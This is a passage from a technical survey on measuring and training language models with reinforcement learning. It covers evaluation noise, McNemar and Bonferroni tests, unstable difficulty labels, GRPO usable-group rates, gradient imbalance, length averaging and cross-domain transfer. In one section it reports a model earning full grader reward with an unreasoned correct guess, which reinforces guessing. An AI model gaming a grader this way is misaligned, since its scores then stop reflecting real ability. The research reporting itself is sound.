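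Prediction noise differs widely between settings. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.3 points across repeated evaluations of its 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, but 4.2 to 5.6 points for its 4-billion-parameter model. A threshold borrowed from another project may therefore be several times too strict or too loose.

Developers can estimate prediction noise more precisely from saved scores for individual prompts than from the totals of a few repeated runs. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions and five runs, estimates from the totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates from the individual scores. Three totals, as in the seed test above, give only a rough idea of the spread.

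### Comparing two checkpoints on the same prompts

A regression is a difference between two checkpoints' scores. When both checkpoints answer the same prompts, much of the data noise cancels because a hard prompt is hard for both. The comparison can then count only the prompts on which the checkpoints differ.

Suppose that between two checkpoints 10% of problems turn from right to wrong and 6% turn from wrong to right, a fall of 4 points. If $b$ problems turned wrong and $c$ turned right, McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses

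$$z = \frac{b - c}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

Values of $z$ beyond 1.96 in either direction occur about 5% of the time when nothing has changed. The last column shows what $z$ would be if the two checkpoints had answered separate sets of prompts and accuracy had fallen from 70% to 66%.

| Prompts | Turned wrong | Turned right | $z$, paired | $z$, separate prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 20 | 12 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
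| 800 | 80 | 48 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

A 4-point drop on 200 prompts could be due to chance, even in the paired test. The same drop on 800 prompts is fairly strong evidence of a change if the comparison was planned in advance. An unpaired test on those 800 results would miss the usual significance threshold.

Pairing helps most when combined with several answers per prompt. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 problems, Wang calculates that a difference between two models at around 50% accuracy must reach 11 points to be significant in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing or averaging several answers lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Checkpoints from one run should benefit at least as much, since they tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, Wang found that the data component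 of the standard error was about a sixth of the prediction component.

With several answers per prompt, the test uses differences in pass rate instead of flips. The evaluator subtracts each prompt's earlier pass rate from its later one, then divides the mean difference across prompts by its standard error. This also avoids treating each flip as a skill gained or lost. If a policy solves a problem half the time, a quarter of repeated pairs of answers will go from right to wrong even without training.

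All these formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Reading tests often include several questions about one passage, and puzzle sets often contain many versions of one template. Two hundred questions about 40 passages provide less information than 200 unrelated questions. Wang's measurements don't correct for this clustering, so the thresholds may be too low for grouped questions. The measurements also cover only tests that score correctness, so the thresholds may not apply to reward-model scores.

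### Noise between neighbouring checkpoints

Even a perfect measurement of each checkpoint would produce a jagged curve, because every update changes the weights a little and some of those changes reverse a few steps later. The checkpoint at such a dip really is worse, but the dip does not show that training is eroding the skill. More prompts or answers cannot remove the dip, so the only way to tell whether the decline lasts is to evaluate more checkpoints.

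In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) measured this variation during pretraining. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on a set of science questions ranged over 1.7 points. They also trained 20 models of that size, ten differing only in random starting weights and ten only in data order. Benchmarks that varied more between the final checkpoints of one run also varied more between separate runs, with $R^2$ values of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order. The final checkpoints of a single run can therefore be used to identify unstable benchmarks without training more models.

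In reinforcement learning, scores may still be rising or falling at the end of a run, and a steady trend inflates the standard deviation across checkpoints. One solution is to fit a line through the last few scores and measure the scatter around it.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports such scatter in two reinforcement learning runs. The team scored many checkpoints from these runs on a quick 19-item test. Every checkpoint passed at least 14 items, but scores fluctuated between neighbouring checkpoints. The team shipped two checkpoints, from steps 690 and 590, that reached the highest score in their runs.

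With one independent attempt at each item, a policy with a constant pass rate of 17 in 19 would score 14 or lower on about 4% of checkpoints, so much of the observed range could be sampling noise. Both runs also had consecutive checkpoints with at least 18 passes, which is better evidence than a single peak. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning with one or a few GPUs, describes a 36-sample evaluation whose ranking changed when the set grew to 500. At 50% accuracy, the larger set reduces the standard error from 8.3 percentage points to 2.2.

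Averaging over neighbouring checkpoints reduces noise from both the weights and the answers. Wang compared two training runs on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. A paired analysis gave a $z$ of 1.7 with one answer per problem, and 3.5 when he averaged each problem's results over five consecutive checkpoints. However, averaging makes a sudden collapse look like a gradual decline across the averaging window. *MaP* (2025), a framework for pretraining, instead averages the weights of neighbouring checkpoints and evaluates the merged model. It reduces noise in the answers separately by using pass@k, which measures a different ability from pass@1.

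A smooth training curve can still mislead. Wang points out that it shows no data noise, because every checkpoint answers the same questions. A model that answered 52 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly at every checkpoint would have a flat curve above that of a model that always answered 50 correctly, but another 100 questions might easily reverse their order. The curve measures performance only on the probe set, so a claim about the whole category needs a standard error that accounts for the choice of prompts.

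Even that standard error leaves out variation between training runs. Wang found that on one benchmark, models that differed only in their training seed showed significant differences more often than the tests' nominal error rate would predict. A significant result shows that two checkpoints differ, but a team needs several runs of each recipe to attribute the difference to a new mixture or reward.

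### Testing many categories at once

At the 5% level, a test of an unchanged category gives a false alarm one time in 20. With 20 unchanged categories and independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. A team that tests those 20 categories at ten checkpoints should expect about ten false alarms over the run.

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 categories, each test needs a $p$-value of at most $0.05/20 = 0.0025$, which corresponds to a $z$ of about 3.0. The fall of 4 points on 800 prompts is no longer significant, since its $z$ of 2.8 corresponds to a $p$-value of 0.0047. The same pattern of flips would be significant with about 910 prompts per category.

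Holm's method is slightly less strict and gives the same protection. It sorts the $p$-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, and stops at the first one above its threshold. Neither method requires independent tests, which matters here because one bad update can lower many categories together. When false alarms are easy to investigate, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure may be a better choice, since it limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged categories instead of trying to prevent every one.

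Retesting flagged categories often requires less testing than using a larger probe set. The team flags any category that changes at the 5% level, then tests only those categories again on new prompts. If nothing has changed and the two tests are independent, each category has a $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ chance of failing both. The chance of any false alarm among 20 categories then falls to about 5%, as it would with a Bonferroni correction. Both checkpoints must answer the new prompts. If the team reuses the old baseline scores and the starting checkpoint happened to do well in one category, every later checkpoint will seem to have regressed there.

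### How reliable a difficulty label is

Subject and language labels usually stay the same when rechecked, but difficulty labels can change because they come from sampled answers. A common rule is to sample eight answers to each prompt from the starting model and label the prompt hard if all eight are wrong. A prompt that the model solves 20% of the time has a $0.8^8 \approx 17\%$ chance of being labeled hard.

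Suppose a model attempts each of 1,000 prompts eight times, and its true pass rate on every prompt is 20%. It will fail all eight attempts on about 168 prompts, which will enter the hard group with a measured score of zero. On the next measurement, that group will score about 20%, an apparent gain of 20 points without any training. The model will also succeed at least four times on about 56 prompts, and if these are labeled "easy", their score will appear to fall from over 50% to about 20%. To avoid both errors, developers can assign the labels from one set of answers and measure the baseline with a fresh set from the same model.

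Chen, He and Zhao identified hard prompts that occasionally produced correct answers yet barely improved in training, and called them unlearnable. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) later examined how far such labels can be trusted. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 1,023 competition maths problems. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and repeated the run with five random seeds.

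The prompts in the published "unlearnable" group improved during training, so the label was too strong. Their reward rose by 0.042 per 100 steps (95% interval 0.026 to 0.059), a little over a third of the 0.112 rise in the group labelled learnable. The easy group's reward rose by 0.380, and the three groups remained separated. Chakma and colleagues compared slopes instead of final rewards because zero-gradient prompts drop out of the training log, so the prompts logged in the last steps may differ from those logged in the first.

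Membership of the group was much less stable. The team gave one checkpoint 128 attempts at every problem and found 292 problems with a pass rate of 10% or less. The published rule excludes problems that never earned a reward in training, since the claim concerns problems with at least some correct answers. If a problem is excluded when it earned no reward in any one of the five runs, 74 problems remain. If it is excluded only when it earned no reward in all five, 228 remain. Labels from a single run left between 145 and 150, so the rule for combining runs mattered far more than the choice of run. Of the 218 problems that the published rule excluded, the model solved 116 at least once in the 128 attempts.

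Most of the disagreement between runs came from sampling. Chakma and colleagues measured the agreement between two sets of prompts as the number in both sets divided by the number in either. With 32 attempts per prompt, sets from separately trained models had an agreement of 0.751. Sets from two evaluations of the same checkpoint had an agreement of 0.798, so resampling alone reproduced about 81% of the disagreement.

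The number of attempts needed for a stable label can be calculated. Let $q_N(p)$ be the chance that a prompt with true pass rate $p$ receives the hard label after $N$ attempts. Two independent evaluations both apply the label with probability $q_N(p)^2$, and at least one does with probability $2q_N(p) - q_N(p)^2$. Averaging each over the distribution $F$ of true pass rates gives the expected agreement:

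$$J_N = \frac{\int q_N(p)^2 \, dF(p)}{\int \left[2q_N(p) - q_N(p)^2\right] dF(p)}$$

With eight attempts and a threshold of 10%, a single success is already too many, so $q_8(p) = (1-p)^8$. For a collection of prompts that all have a pass rate of 2%, the formula gives an agreement of 0.74. At a pass rate of 10% it gives 0.27, and at 20% only 0.09. Prompts near or somewhat above the threshold therefore cause most of the instability. For the 1,023 maths problems, the calculation gave these values:

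| Attempts per prompt | Predicted agreement | Measured agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.632 | |
| 16 | 0.727 | |
| 40 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| 64 | 0.840 | 0.874 |
| 128 | 0.876 | 0.877 |
| 242 | 0.90 | |
| 2,111 | 0.95 | |

The team fixed its predictions for 40 and 64 attempts before collecting the answers, and both measurements fell within the predicted intervals. The last two rows extrapolate beyond the 128 attempts used for the fit. All the values depend on this model, dataset and threshold, and a dataset with fewer prompts near the threshold would need fewer attempts.

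Agreement also depends on how the attempts are combined. It was 0.877 when the team pooled 128 attempts into one estimate, but fell to 0.791 when the team split them into four blocks of 32 and required the hard label in every block. Requiring several noisy labels to agree favours prompts far below the threshold and discards those close to it.

Difficulty can still be a useful category. Chakma and colleagues also trained models with two versions of the rule, one that removed 5.0% of the usable training signal and one that removed 27.6%. After five runs with each, held-out accuracy differed by less than one point, although the experiment could not reliably detect a difference that small. Noisy labels are a larger problem for claims about individual prompts than for the average of a large group measured with fresh answers. Leaving a margin between the "hard" and "medium" bands would remove many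 of the prompts most likely to switch between them.

### Categories that the model chooses

In all the divisions so far, the prompt determines the category. Sometimes the answer determines it instead, for example when developers group solutions by the language the model wrote them in. In *MaD-RL*, a study at Meta, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to spread its answers over five categories in chosen proportions while still solving the problems. The categories were natural languages for maths and programming languages for code, and the evaluation prompts did not specify a language.

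The paper warns that accuracy within such a category does not measure competence alone, because it also depends on which problems the model answers in that language. Suppose a model solves 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones in any language, and the test contains equal numbers of each. If it answers all the easy problems in Hindi and all the hard ones in English, its Hindi accuracy is 90%. If it later answers half of the hard problems in Hindi too, its Hindi accuracy falls to 70%, although its ability in Hindi has not changed.

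Kulkarni and colleagues calculate accuracy in each category by pooling correct answers and attempts across 12 runs for each type of reward. Averaging the 12 rates instead would give a run with two answers in a category as much weight as one with 80. They also omit any category with fewer than 30 pooled answers. On a set of school maths problems, accuracy in Hindi rose from 60.5% before reinforcement learning to between 65.9% and 70.6%, depending on the reward and target. In the programming experiment, accuracy in C++ fell from 46.5% to between 35.2% and 43.8%.

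Both guards address small counts, but not which problems the model answers in Hindi. The Hindi gain may reflect better Hindi, easier problems answered in Hindi, or some of each. Thirty answers is also a small sample, with a standard error of 9 percentage points at 50% accuracy, and more if several of the answers concern the same problem.

Assigning the category in the prompt prevents the model from selecting it. If every checkpoint must answer the same problems once in each language, a difference between checkpoints no longer depends on which language the model prefers. The evaluator can separately report the share of answers in each language when the prompt doesn't specify one. In the Gnani.AI run, grouping by the language of the question kept the Indian-language questions together and revealed the fall. Grouping by the language of the answer would have moved most of them into the English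 group as the model switched to English.

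## Why some categories learn faster than others

Even when two categories have equal mixture weights in a run, one can improve measurably while the other barely changes. The slower category may be getting fewer usable prompts, weaker updates, or strong updates that do little for its reward. Answer length can also change how much of the training a category receives.

### How often a prompt gives an update

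GRPO learns from a prompt only if its rollouts earn different rewards. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, all $G$ rollouts succeed with probability $p^G$ and all fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. The chance that the group gives an update is therefore

$$u(p) = 1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

| Success rate | Groups of 8 that give an update | Groups of 16 that give an update |
| --- | --- | --- |
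| 0.5 | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 83% | 97% |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 57% | 81% |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 34% | 56% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 8% | 15% |

If two categories have equal weights but success rates of 0.5 and 0.05, then with groups of eight rollouts the first supplies about 75% of the usable prompts and the second about 25%. Larger groups narrow the gap but use more rollouts per prompt. At a success rate of 0.05, 1,000 rollouts yield about 42 usable groups of eight or 35 usable groups of 16.

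A category's average success rate is not enough to predict the share of its groups that give an update. If the policy always solves half of the prompts and never solves the rest, the average is 0.5 but no group gives an update. Any spread in success rates between prompts lowers the usable share below the value in the table, so developers have to measure that share.

Ramesh and colleagues measured the effect on ARC, the abstract pattern puzzles with the high zero-gradient rate. One variant of their method raised the weights of weak tasks without correcting for the filter. It gave ARC a mean weight of about 0.80, but ARC made up only about 0.45 of the filtered batch. Those averages imply that an ARC prompt was about a fifth as likely to survive the filter as a prompt from the other two tasks.

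Raising the weight further is a poor remedy. In a second comparison, ARC had a mean weight of 0.63 and a batch share of 0.36 without category quotas, and accuracy on it reached 62.4%. With quotas, its mean weight and batch share were both 0.43, and accuracy was 64.8%.

### How large the advantages are

Usable groups also differ in the size of their advantages. In a group where a fraction $q$ of the rollouts is correct, the average absolute advantage is

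$$\overline{|A|} = q\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}} + (1-q)\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}} = 2\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

The two terms are equal, so correct and wrong rollouts contribute the same total. The average is 1 when half of the rollouts are correct and 0.66 when one in eight is correct.

In a very large group, $q$ is close to the true success rate $p$, and the average is close to $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. In a group of eight, $q$ varies by chance and is sometimes 0 or 1, which lowers the average.

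| Success rate | $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | Average over all groups of 8 | Average over usable groups of 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| 0.2 or 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.67 |

The average advantage in a usable group is about three quarters as large for a prompt with a 5% success rate as for one with a 50% success rate. Hard categories learn more slowly mostly because fewer of their groups are usable, so replacing the unusable groups with usable ones from the same category closes most of the gap.

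The formula is symmetrical, so a category at 95% has the same average advantage as one at 5%. The weak signal is an obstacle only for the harder category, which has 95 points left to gain, while the easier one has five.

A simplified policy with one adjustable number, the log-odds of a correct answer, shows roughly how a category's success rate $p$ affects its learning speed. With large groups, the expected GRPO update to the log-odds is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A small change in the log-odds changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much, so the success rate rises at a speed proportional to $(p(1-p))^{3/2}$. A category at 5% then improves about a twelfth as fast as one at 50%. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the exponent is 2 and the 5% category improves about 1/28 as fast.

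In this model, the success rate follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Two equally learnable categories can have very different success rates at step 100 because one started further along the curve. Real policies share weights across prompts, so training on easier categories can also help a hard one, but a flat curve early in training still doesn't mean that a category can't be learned.

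### Why a large gradient does not mean a large gain

The policy update multiplies the advantage by the gradient of the answer's log-probability, which depends on the task and the text of the answer. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) measured the gradients of whole tasks during GRPO training of instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

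Each model trained on two mixtures. The first combined contest programming (Code), arithmetic puzzles with a target number (Countdown), competition maths (MATH) and questions about financial tables and text (FinQA). The second combined the difficult DeepScaleR maths set, MATH and basic Arithmetic. Each batch sampled the tasks in its mixture with equal probability.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the squared gradient norm for Code was up to 15 times that for MATH. The squared norm for Arithmetic reached 33 times that of the other maths tasks, so its gradient norm was about 5.7 times theirs. If the three maths gradients had been orthogonal at that moment, Arithmetic would have contributed 33/35, or 94%, of the squared length of their sum.

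Wu and colleagues compared these gradient norms with learning gains, which they defined as the average training reward over a window of steps after a given point minus the average over the window before it. Code had the largest gradients in its mixture but some of the smallest gains. Among the maths tasks, arithmetic still had the largest gradients in the second half of training but had the smallest gains.

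They then sampled tasks according to gradient size, giving each task at least a 10% share. If the tasks with large gradients had the most to gain, average test accuracy should have risen.

| Model | Mixture | Equal sampling | Sampling by gradient size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Four domains | 52.4 | 50.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Maths | 63.3 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Four domains | 46.6 | 46.1 |
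| Llama-3.2-3B | Maths | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Four domains | 62.0 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Maths | 69.7 | 66.0 |

Accuracy fell in five of the six comparisons. On the four-domain mixture, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 1.5 points on Code and lost 6.0 on Countdown. Some of the differences in the table are small enough to be noise, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that sampling by gradient size is always worse. They conclude more narrowly that gradient size is an unreliable guide to learning gains across tasks, and the evidence supports this well.

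None of the usual training statistics explained the imbalance. Within a task, gradients grew with the absolute advantage, but at the same advantage MATH had much smaller gradients than FinQA. Average reward had no consistent relationship with gradient size across tasks. Prompt length didn't explain the imbalance either, since FinQA had the longest prompts in its mixture (about 1,160 tokens) and Arithmetic had the shortest in its mixture (about 105), yet both had large gradients. Wu and colleagues attribute the imbalance to inherent differences between tasks, which leaves the cause unexplained.

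A category's gradient norm can be a poor guide to its learning gains because the gradient describes only the slope at the current weights. A very small step along a category's own gradient raises its objective in proportion to the squared norm, but the total gain available also depends on curvature. If a category's reward falls away from its maximum along a parabola with curvature $a$, the remaining gain where the slope is $g$ is $g^2/(2a)$. A category with 33 times the squared gradient and 33 times the curvature of another therefore has the same amount left to gain. Sampling noise also inflates the norm, especially when a category has few rollouts in the batch.

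A large gradient in one category does not show that the model is learning that category quickly or that it should get more prompts, so gradient size is a weak diagnostic for comparing categories. The gradient norm is still useful for identifying which category dominates the shared update and for following one category over time. The change in probe-set score per training step is a better measure of progress.

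### Why hard problems gain less

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, studied difficulty within a single subject. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH and discarded the problems the trained model never solved. They sorted the rest into difficulty bands by the model's accuracy over 64 answers and trained a separate policy on each band.

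Reward rose clearly on the easy bands and hardly at all on the hard ones, even though each policy trained only on its own band. Gradient norms were also smaller on the harder bands. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that, within a task, larger gradients tend to accompany larger learning gains.

However, the sorting exaggerates the contrast. Problems on which the model didn't improve during the first run were more likely to end up in a hard band, so the hard bands partly select for slow learning. Sorting by the starting model's accuracy would have avoided this.

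Nguyen and colleagues attribute the slow progress to primacy bias, a tendency to keep relying on what the model learned first, in this case during pretraining. They argue that reinforcement learning changes the weights so little that the model keeps its original internal features, which suit easy problems better than hard ones. To test the claim that the weights move little, they approximated several published models by a linear expansion around their starting weights. The KL divergence between each model and its approximation was between 0.04 and 0.13 after reinforcement learning, compared with 12.7 and 17.9 for two models after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers.

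A small experiment with handwritten digits supports the second half. The team pretrained a classifier on data in which some digits were much rarer than others, then trained it further with GRPO. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the classifier took to learn the rare digits.

Both results are consistent with primacy bias, but a shortage of usable groups would also slow learning on hard problems. With the 16 rollouts per prompt used for language models, 44% of groups give no update when the success rate is 5%. An experiment that gave easy and hard problems the same number of usable groups would help separate the two explanations. If hard problems still lagged by more than their smaller advantages would predict, the case for primacy bias would be much stronger.

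Training on hard problems had a different effect on pass@128. After 512 steps, the Qwen model scored as follows on three sets of maths problems:

| Training data | OlympiadBench | Minerva | MATH-500 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 68.8 | 53.9 | 94.3 |
| Full dataset | 67.9 | 48.8 | 93.2 |
| Easy problems | 66.4 | 49.2 | 92.5 |
| Hard problems | 69.9 | 53.0 | 94.5 |

Of the three training sets, hard problems gave the best result on every benchmark. Compared with the starting model, though, scores on two benchmarks rose by only 1.1 and 0.2 points, and Minerva fell by 0.9. After training on hard problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct fell from 61.0 to 57.8 on OlympiadBench and from 91.3 to 89.1 on MATH-500, though it fell further with the full dataset. Each setting had a single run. The evidence that training on hard problems limits the loss of pass@k is stronger than the evidence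 that it raises pass@k.

As hard-only training of the Qwen model continued from 512 to 2,048 steps, average MATH-500 accuracy and overall pass@128 both fell, but pass@128 kept rising on problems that the starting model had never solved. Splitting the results by initial difficulty revealed both trends, which partly cancelled out in the overall score.

### Medium problems help more reliably

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* sorted problems by how often the starting model solved them in eight attempts. Problems it never solved counted as hard, those with a high success rate as easy, and the rest as medium. The paper trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each group.

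Medium problems produced the largest gains on both models. Easy problems gave smaller but stable gains, and hard ones were the least effective. Training on only the easy and medium problems worked better than training on the full dataset.

The team also varied the number of attempts that defined the groups. Allowing two, four and then eight attempts added progressively harder problems to the set that the model had solved at least once. Training on this set nearly always gave better results as the set grew. Results from training on the unsolved problems varied between models and benchmarks, with no steady trend.

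To see where the variation came from, the team trained on one problem at a time, ten from each group. Training on a single easy or medium problem usually preserved or improved accuracy on other maths problems. Some hard problems also improved it, but many reduced it sharply, sometimes to below the starting model's level. In the paper's plotted example, the policy eventually earned a high reward on the hard problem, but only after moving much further from the reference model than it did on the easy and medium ones.

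Rare successes on hard problems can be lucky guesses. In one case, the model answered a geometry problem with the correct number and no reasoning, and the grader gave it full reward. GRPO gives a lone success in a group of eight an advantage of +2.65, so a single lucky answer can strongly reinforce guessing. A problem of medium difficulty usually has several correct rollouts, so one lucky answer has less influence.

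The two teams measured different things, which could explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Nguyen and colleagues. A policy can keep a high pass@128, meaning that it solves many problems at least once in 128 attempts, while its accuracy on a single attempt stagnates. The hard groups also differed. Nguyen and colleagues kept only problems that a trained model had solved at least once, whereas the other team's hard group contained problems that the starting model had failed eight times.

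When a category learns slowly, a developer first needs to know whether the policy ever solves its prompts for the right reasons. If it occasionally does, more rollouts or slightly easier prompts may be enough to start improvement. If nearly all the successes are guesses, more training on the same prompts may do harm.

### How averaging weights long answers

GRPO computes a term for every token and then has to combine these terms into one objective. It can average within each answer first and then across answers, or average over all tokens at once:

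$$J_{\text{answer}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \phi_{i,t} \qquad\qquad J_{\text{token}} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \phi_{i,t}}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} T_i}$$

Here $T_i$ is the length of answer $i$, $\phi_{i,t}$ is the term for its token $t$, and $n$ is the number of answers. Standard GRPO uses the first rule, while DAPO and Dr. GRPO use versions of the second.

Suppose a batch contains equal numbers of chat answers with 1,000 tokens and maths answers with 8,000. Averaging by answer gives each category half the weight, but each maths token counts an eighth as much as a chat token. Averaging over all tokens in the batch gives maths 89% of the weight and chat 11%. The effect on the policy may be less lopsided, because the contributions of different tokens partly cancel.

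A category's share of the update also depends on which answers the software averages tokens over. *Balanced Aggregation* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines the average separately for each prompt's group of answers. Every prompt then has the same total weight, and length affects only the relative weight of answers to the same prompt. Two programs that both use token averaging can therefore give a category with long answers very different shares of the update.

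Huang and colleagues show that, even within a group, token averaging weights the correct answers by their average length and the wrong answers by theirs. If wrong answers are twice as long, the push away from them gets twice the weight. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that wrong answers are much longer than correct ones. In a category where failed attempts tend to be longer, token averaging will suppress failures more strongly than it reinforces successes.

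Huang and colleagues propose averaging tokens separately over correct and wrong answers, then combining the two averages according to the number of answers in each set. They compared the three rules on two models and two maths datasets over 500 training steps. This table gives average accuracy at the last step over five maths benchmarks and one coding benchmark:

| Model and dataset | By answer | By token | Balanced |
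| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 34.5 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 44.8 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 31.7 | 32.9 | 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 46.1 | 43.5 | 46.4 |

The balanced rule came first in three of the four settings, but two of those leads were only 0.3 points. Neither of the two standard rules was always better than the other. All the training data were maths problems, so the experiment does not measure how the rules divide an update between categories with different answer lengths. A developer can check this by logging each category's share of tokens and its share of the weight in the objective.

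### When long answers finish late

Length also affects which answers reach the trainer. In asynchronous training, where the system generates rollouts while updating the model, an early excess of quick rollouts can shift the mixture by much more than the few percentage points measured over Step3.7's whole run.

In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained a 15-billion-parameter model on five categories at once. The target shares were 40% maths, 25% code, 15% logic puzzles, 10% instruction following and 10% function calling. In the first logged window of 2,928 completed rollouts, function calling made up 20.5%, about twice its target, and logic puzzles only 5.7%, just over a third of theirs. The imbalance might have been even larger if the sampler had not begun correcting it after 50 completions.

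The sampler compares each category's share of completed rollouts with its target and draws more prompts from categories that are below target. By step 250, after 683,000 rollouts, the average deviation from target was 0.027 percentage points. But the sampler counts rollouts before the software removes zero-gradient groups, so a hard category can meet its target and still supply too little of the update. Pardinas and colleagues did not compare this sampler with a fixed one, so the effect of the correction on accuracy is unknown.

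Counting groups only after the filter can stall training. *MintAct* (2026), which describes an agent that operates software through its visual interface, sets a quota of usable groups per category for each update. Generation time and the rate of usable groups both vary by an order of magnitude between its categories. If every group from one category has zero advantage, that category never fills its quota and the trainer waits indefinitely, so the system needs a fallback.

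Long answers are also more likely to be stale, meaning that an older version of the policy generated some or all of their tokens. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the time a rollout spends in generation from the time it waits for the trainer, and only generation time depends on answer length. In data from *DORA* (2026), an asynchronous training system, answers one version old had a median length of 1,495 tokens, compared with 1,015 for current ones.

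The older answers in that system also had a lower pass rate, 55.6% against 58.9%. The gap disappeared when the team compared prompts of similar difficulty, so it came from harder prompts, which tend to have longer answers. This suggests that slightly old answers are no worse in quality, but a pass rate does not measure how well the policy learns from them.

Rules that limit the staleness of rollouts can change the mixture of categories in training. The system in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) drops a rollout when too small a fraction of its tokens is recent. Such a rule will tend to remove more rollouts from categories with long answers, unless the sampler compensates. The system also groups finished rollouts by length when it builds a batch, so that the policy does not learn a false link between length and reward from an early excess of short answers.

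## How training on one category changes the others

The policy uses the same weights for every category in the training mixture, so an update from one category also changes its answers in the others. Researchers call this effect transfer when it improves performance in another category and interference when it reduces performance.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reported an early case of interference. Reinforcement learning from human preferences lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Adding updates that raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text reduced these drops but did not remove them all. More recent experiments train on one category at a time, so researchers can trace a drop to its source.

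### The transfer matrix

To build a transfer matrix, a team trains a separate copy of the model on each category and tests every copy on all the categories. If $s_j(i)$ is the score in category $j$ after training on category $i$ alone, and $s_j(0)$ is the starting score, the entries are

$$T_{ij} = s_j(i) - s_j(0)$$

The diagonal holds each category's gain from its own data. Off the diagonal, positive entries are transfer and negative ones are interference.

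Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, measured a complete matrix for Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters. Each copy trained on 5,000 examples of maths, science, logic or puzzles. The logic problems were knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each speaker either always lies or always tells the truth, and the puzzle set drew on 36 other types. The gains in percentage points were:

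| Training data | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training on logic puzzles improved maths almost as much as training on maths did, but logic improved little without logic data. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a lot of maths in pretraining, so almost any reinforcement learning brings out that skill.

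Some of this transfer may have little to do with reasoning. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. The starting model scored about 10%, which suggests many of its answers were in a form the grader could not use. After maths training it scored 19.6%, still below guessing, so the 9-point gain isn't evidence that the model got better at science. Small differences between cells are also unreliable, because the four copies began as the same model but their first recorded maths scores ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%.

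Training a separate model on each of six categories and testing every model on all six takes six training runs and produces a matrix of 36 scores. Training on every combination of the categories would take 63 runs, and there are 720 orders in which to train on all six one after another. Developers can also merge the weights of the six single-category models instead of training one model on a mixture. But the matrix describes only one starting model after one length of training, and it predicts the effect of a mixture only if the effects of the separate categories add together.

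### Which categories gain from the others

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six categories: maths, code, science, logic, simulation (working out a program's inputs or outputs without running it) and questions about tables. They took 3,000 examples of each from Guru, their collection of 92,000 problems with verifiable rewards. They trained the base versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on each category's examples alone and on all 18,000 together.

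Scores in maths, code and science improved when the model trained on other categories. Scores on logic, simulation and table questions improved little without training data from their own category. The pattern was similar at both model sizes but depended on the difficulty of the test. Training on other categories readily raised scores on easier tests, such as MATH500 and the coding benchmark HumanEval, but helped much less on AIME 2024 and the harder coding problems of LiveCodeBench.

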